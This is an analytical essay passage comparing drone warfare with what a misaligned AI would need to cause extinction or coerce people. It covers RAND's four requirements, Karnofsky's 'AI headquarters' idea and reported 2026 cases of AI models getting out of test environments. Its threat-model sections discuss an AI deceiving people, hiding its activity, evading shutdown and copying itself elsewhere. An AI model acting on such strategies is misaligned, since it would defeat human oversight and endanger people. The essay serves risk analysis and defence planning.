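Michael Vermeer of RAND, an American research organisation, led a small team that studied whether AI could cause human extinction. As he explains in Scientific American's *Could AI Really Kill Off Humans?*, the team started from the hypothesis that no one could describe a scenario in which AI was conclusively an extinction threat, then tried to find one involving nuclear war, disease or climate change.

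Human extinction would be very hard to cause. A disease that killed 99.99% of people would still leave about 800,000 alive, and a few thousand might be enough for the species to recover. The team thought some people would probably survive even if an AI launched every nuclear weapon. It couldn't rule out extinction by engineered disease or by extreme, deliberate warming, but found that either would be immensely difficult.

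The team concluded that an AI would need four things to succeed:

- an objective to cause extinction;
- control of the physical systems that create the threat;
- the ability to persuade people to help and to hide what it was doing;
- the ability to keep going without people.

The middle two closely resemble the drone's need for a forward base and a willing host. The last goes further than anything the United States needed in its drone campaigns, because American society kept functioning throughout.

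A list of four requirements can make the danger look smaller than it is, because the requirements are hardly independent. An AI capable enough to run its own factories would probably also be good at hiding its plans. If each requirement had a 50% chance of being met, all four would be met only about 6% of the time if the chances were independent, but the combined chance could be much closer to 50% if they were linked. These percentages are invented, and Vermeer's team was sceptical of attempts to forecast the odds of extinction.

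Existential Risk Observatory's *Yes RAND, AI Could Really Cause Human Extinction* disputes the RAND team's overall scepticism and points out that many leading AI researchers have warned of this outcome. Those warnings are a reason to take the danger seriously, but they don't answer the physical questions the team asked.

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares are much more pessimistic. In their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), they argue that people would lose a fight against a superintelligence, an AI far more capable than any human. Soares told the podcast Clearer Thinking that such an AI could kill people as a side effect of using the world's resources for something else. On this view, an AI could cause extinction without intending to, which casts some doubt on the first item in RAND's list.

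Much of the case in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* depends on technology that doesn't exist yet. The book's online *Resources for Chapter 6* discuss what an advanced AI might invent and why keeping up with it would be "a dicey affair". Cotra also takes seriously the idea that AIs could skip humanoid robots and design tiny, partly biological machines that copy themselves. *The Case for AI Doom Rests on Three Unsettled Questions* (Kraus, 2025) is a more sceptical review of the book.

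Some advances in drones came quickly and others slowly. The CIA had no way to strike bin Laden when it first filmed him in Afghanistan, but armed Predators were flying there about a year later. It took another 21 years for a crew to land a Reaper by satellite on a combat deployment. We can infer little from either case about how quickly a superintelligence could work, because human engineers did all of the inventing and human officials set the priorities.

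An AI that still depended on people would have a strong reason not to kill them. AI Impacts argues that by killing them, such an AI would risk its future on untested skills unless it had first shown that it could run its whole supply chain. Good robot hands would not be enough, because learning a trade takes practice even with hands that work. This is a good argument about an AI that plans carefully and values its own survival, but it gives little reassurance about an AI that misjudges its abilities or a group of people who are willing to die.

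Coercion might require even less than a catastrophe, because a threat can work without being carried out. Mir and Moore attributed most of the fall in violence in Waziristan to fear of further strikes, but the CIA maintained that fear by striking often. An AI that wanted people to obey it for years would probably also have to keep proving that it could hurt them, unless its first threat was so terrible that nobody dared to defy it.

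### An attacker that is already inside

Drones had to cross borders to reach their targets, but an AI's customers may install it next to the people it could threaten. AIs already help run businesses in many countries, and over time they may run more of the vehicles and machinery there. In Boulding's terms, an AI could have almost no distance over which to lose strength. Ukraine spent 18 months smuggling drones towards Russian air bases, while an AI might be able to use robots that customers had already bought and set up.

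RAND warns that millions of robots might one day be "a software update away" from serving a hostile AI. It also thinks that robots' benefits will outweigh their risks in most settings, and that existing security practices could reduce the danger if people followed them properly. For now, the number of capable robots limits the threat, because a software update would not make a robot that can only carry boxes across a warehouse good at fighting.

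Computer attacks don't require robots or a runway. During tests in 2026, AI models got into real computer systems outside the test. The Institute for Law & AI's *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting—If We're Lucky* discusses an incident involving OpenAI and Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. It also lists two that came to light later, a May incident involving the public software library RubyGems and a June breach of an Australian government health portal.

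These incidents are evidence that AI can already move from one organisation's computers into another's without a person directing each step. They also count somewhat against Narayanan and Kapoor's view that keeping AI under control doesn't seem particularly hard, even if its goals are wrong. But an AI that can get into a system may still be unable to keep control of it against its owners, let alone force people to obey. The Institute for Law & AI warns that incidents may go unreported under both European and American rules, so the public cases may be only some of them.

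An attack on computers can have physical effects if those computers control water, electricity or transport. In *Infinite Potential*, Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues (2025) ran an exercise four times in which participants played senior American officials responding to a "robot insurgency". According to RAND, the AI in that scenario controls robots, drones, and power and water systems. The exercise can help officials find gaps in their plans, but it starts by assuming that the AI has seized these systems, so it is not evidence that an AI could do so.

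Being inside a society would also help an AI with what Mir calls legibility, or detailed knowledge of the local population. An AI with access to phones, cameras and company records might have much of this knowledge from the start. It would know far less about places like rural Somalia, where even the Pentagon collected little phone data.

Even good records can be wrong about what is there. The school in Minab was still listed as a military site in the American target database years after an analyst had noticed the change. An AI with access to both the database and the analyst's note might have noticed that they conflicted. If nobody had written the note, the AI would have needed a recent picture or a person nearby to learn of the change.

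### Could people switch it off?

An AI using force at a distance would be in a weaker position than the United States was in one respect. The people American drones attacked could hardly ever reach the pilots in Nevada, but an AI's opponents might be able to walk into the building it runs on, cut its power or bomb it. Data centres are large, fixed and easy to find on a map, much like the refineries that Ukraine has been hitting from more than 2,000 km away.

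Karnofsky thinks the AIs could get around this objection. Human allies could rent servers in their own names, or AIs could fake their activity so that a company believed they were doing its work. They could then build up an "AI headquarters" safe from shutdown, perhaps spread over many sites. He thinks a fairly small amount of property could house a huge population of AIs.

Electricity makes that last claim doubtful. Suppose a chip can do $10^{15}$ operations a second and draws one kilowatt, including cooling, which is roughly right for an Nvidia chip of 2022 at full speed. It could run ten of Karnofsky's copies at 100 watts each. The demand would then be:

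| Copies running | Power needed | Could it be hidden? |
|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 1 megawatt | Fairly easily, among ordinary business customers |
| 1 million | 100 megawatts | With difficulty, since this is a large data centre |
| 300 million | 30 gigawatts | Hardly, since this is the output of about 30 large nuclear reactors |

Newer chips use less power for the same work, and better software could reduce power use further. Even so, a larger number of AIs would be harder to hide, much as an airfield is harder to hide than a relay station. Ten thousand skilled AI workers could do a lot of damage through computers, but they wouldn't rival humanity in number. To run all 300 million, the AIs would probably have to keep using data centres that people knew about and believed were safe.

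People might know about the danger and still not act. Pakistan chose not to shoot at American drones, and Germany chose not to shut the Ramstein relay. A government might hesitate to switch off an AI if doing so would harm the businesses and hospitals that relied on it, especially if the evidence was unclear. Karnofsky similarly thinks an AI headquarters could become powerful enough that people would be reluctant to attack it while the scale of the threat was still ambiguous.

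Saudi Arabia's refusal in 2026 hurt the Americans more than losing Shamsi had, partly because it came with little warning. A surprise shutdown would likewise leave an AI less time to copy itself elsewhere, while months of public debate beforehand would give it plenty of time to prepare.

### Without law, politics or patience

The United States limited its drone strikes in ways that a misaligned AI or a ruthless group might not. In early 2012, its special operations unit for Yemen and Somalia had only 14 people on its list of approved targets. President Obama later required near certainty that no civilians would die. Caution was also part of the reason the United States carried out only one strike in Afghanistan after 2021, so the low number of strikes is weak evidence of what the aircraft could have done without such limits.

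An attacker who didn't care whom it killed would also need far less intelligence. The CIA spent months confirming that the man on the Kabul balcony was Ayman al-Zawahiri and planning how to spare his family. Someone who wanted only to terrify Kabul could have skipped that work. The drone campaigns' dependence on informants thus applies mainly to attackers who want to kill or control particular people.

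But restraint also helped the United States keep its partners. Pakistan cooperated partly because the strikes killed its own enemies, and Gulf governments hosted American forces because they wanted protection. An AI that openly attacked everyone would struggle to find hosts. It would have to deceive people, threaten them or offer some a better deal than the rest, and any of these could fail once the violence started.

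Narayanan and Kapoor mainly argue that AI's effects depend on how people deploy it, and that organisations and laws usually change slowly. But in the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?*, published in May 2026, they accept that an attacker can move faster than everyone else because it doesn't have to wait for organisations to adopt AI. The danger then depends on whether a new ability helps attackers or defenders more.

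They propose strengthening the defences outside the AI. A biological attack, for example, still requires materials, equipment and practical skill, and governments can watch for all three whatever software an attacker uses. They think limits on access to AI would gain only a few months, because models that anyone can download follow closely behind the best ones. The drone campaigns partly support this approach. Control of runways and airspace constrained the United States, a very capable attacker, though it often found a way round when it had enough time.

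### Where other evidence is needed

The drone record is fairly strong evidence that, until robots can do the work of mechanics, miners and electricians, an AI that wanted to use physical force for years would need many people to keep working for it. Those people could strike, run away or sabotage the machines if they knew what was happening and dared to act. This is not a permanent law, because it is based on what machines could do between 2001 and 2026.

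A small group with an AI would start with some advantages that a misaligned AI would lack. The group might already control soldiers, bank accounts or a government, and so have bases and local knowledge from the beginning. Drone campaigns are better evidence about this case than about a misaligned AI, since they also involved a few leaders directing machines and paying others to help. The group's leaders would still need mechanics, but they could hire them.

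The drone record offers almost no evidence about how well an AI could recruit people, because human officers did all the recruiting. Researchers could study this by giving AI agents a budget to hire strangers for harmless tasks, then measuring how often the strangers complete the tasks and how often they ask what the work is for. Such trials would show how well an AI can recruit with payment alone, but they would not test Narayanan and Kapoor's prediction, which is about persuading people to act against their self-interest.

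Estimating when AI could become self-sufficient also requires separate measurements. Cotra thinks that weaker milestones, such as how many people a given AI population still needs and how much training those people must have, will probably be more useful to policymakers than the date of full independence. Power companies and chip manufacturers could start by counting the staff who must be on site and estimating how long the equipment would keep running without them there.
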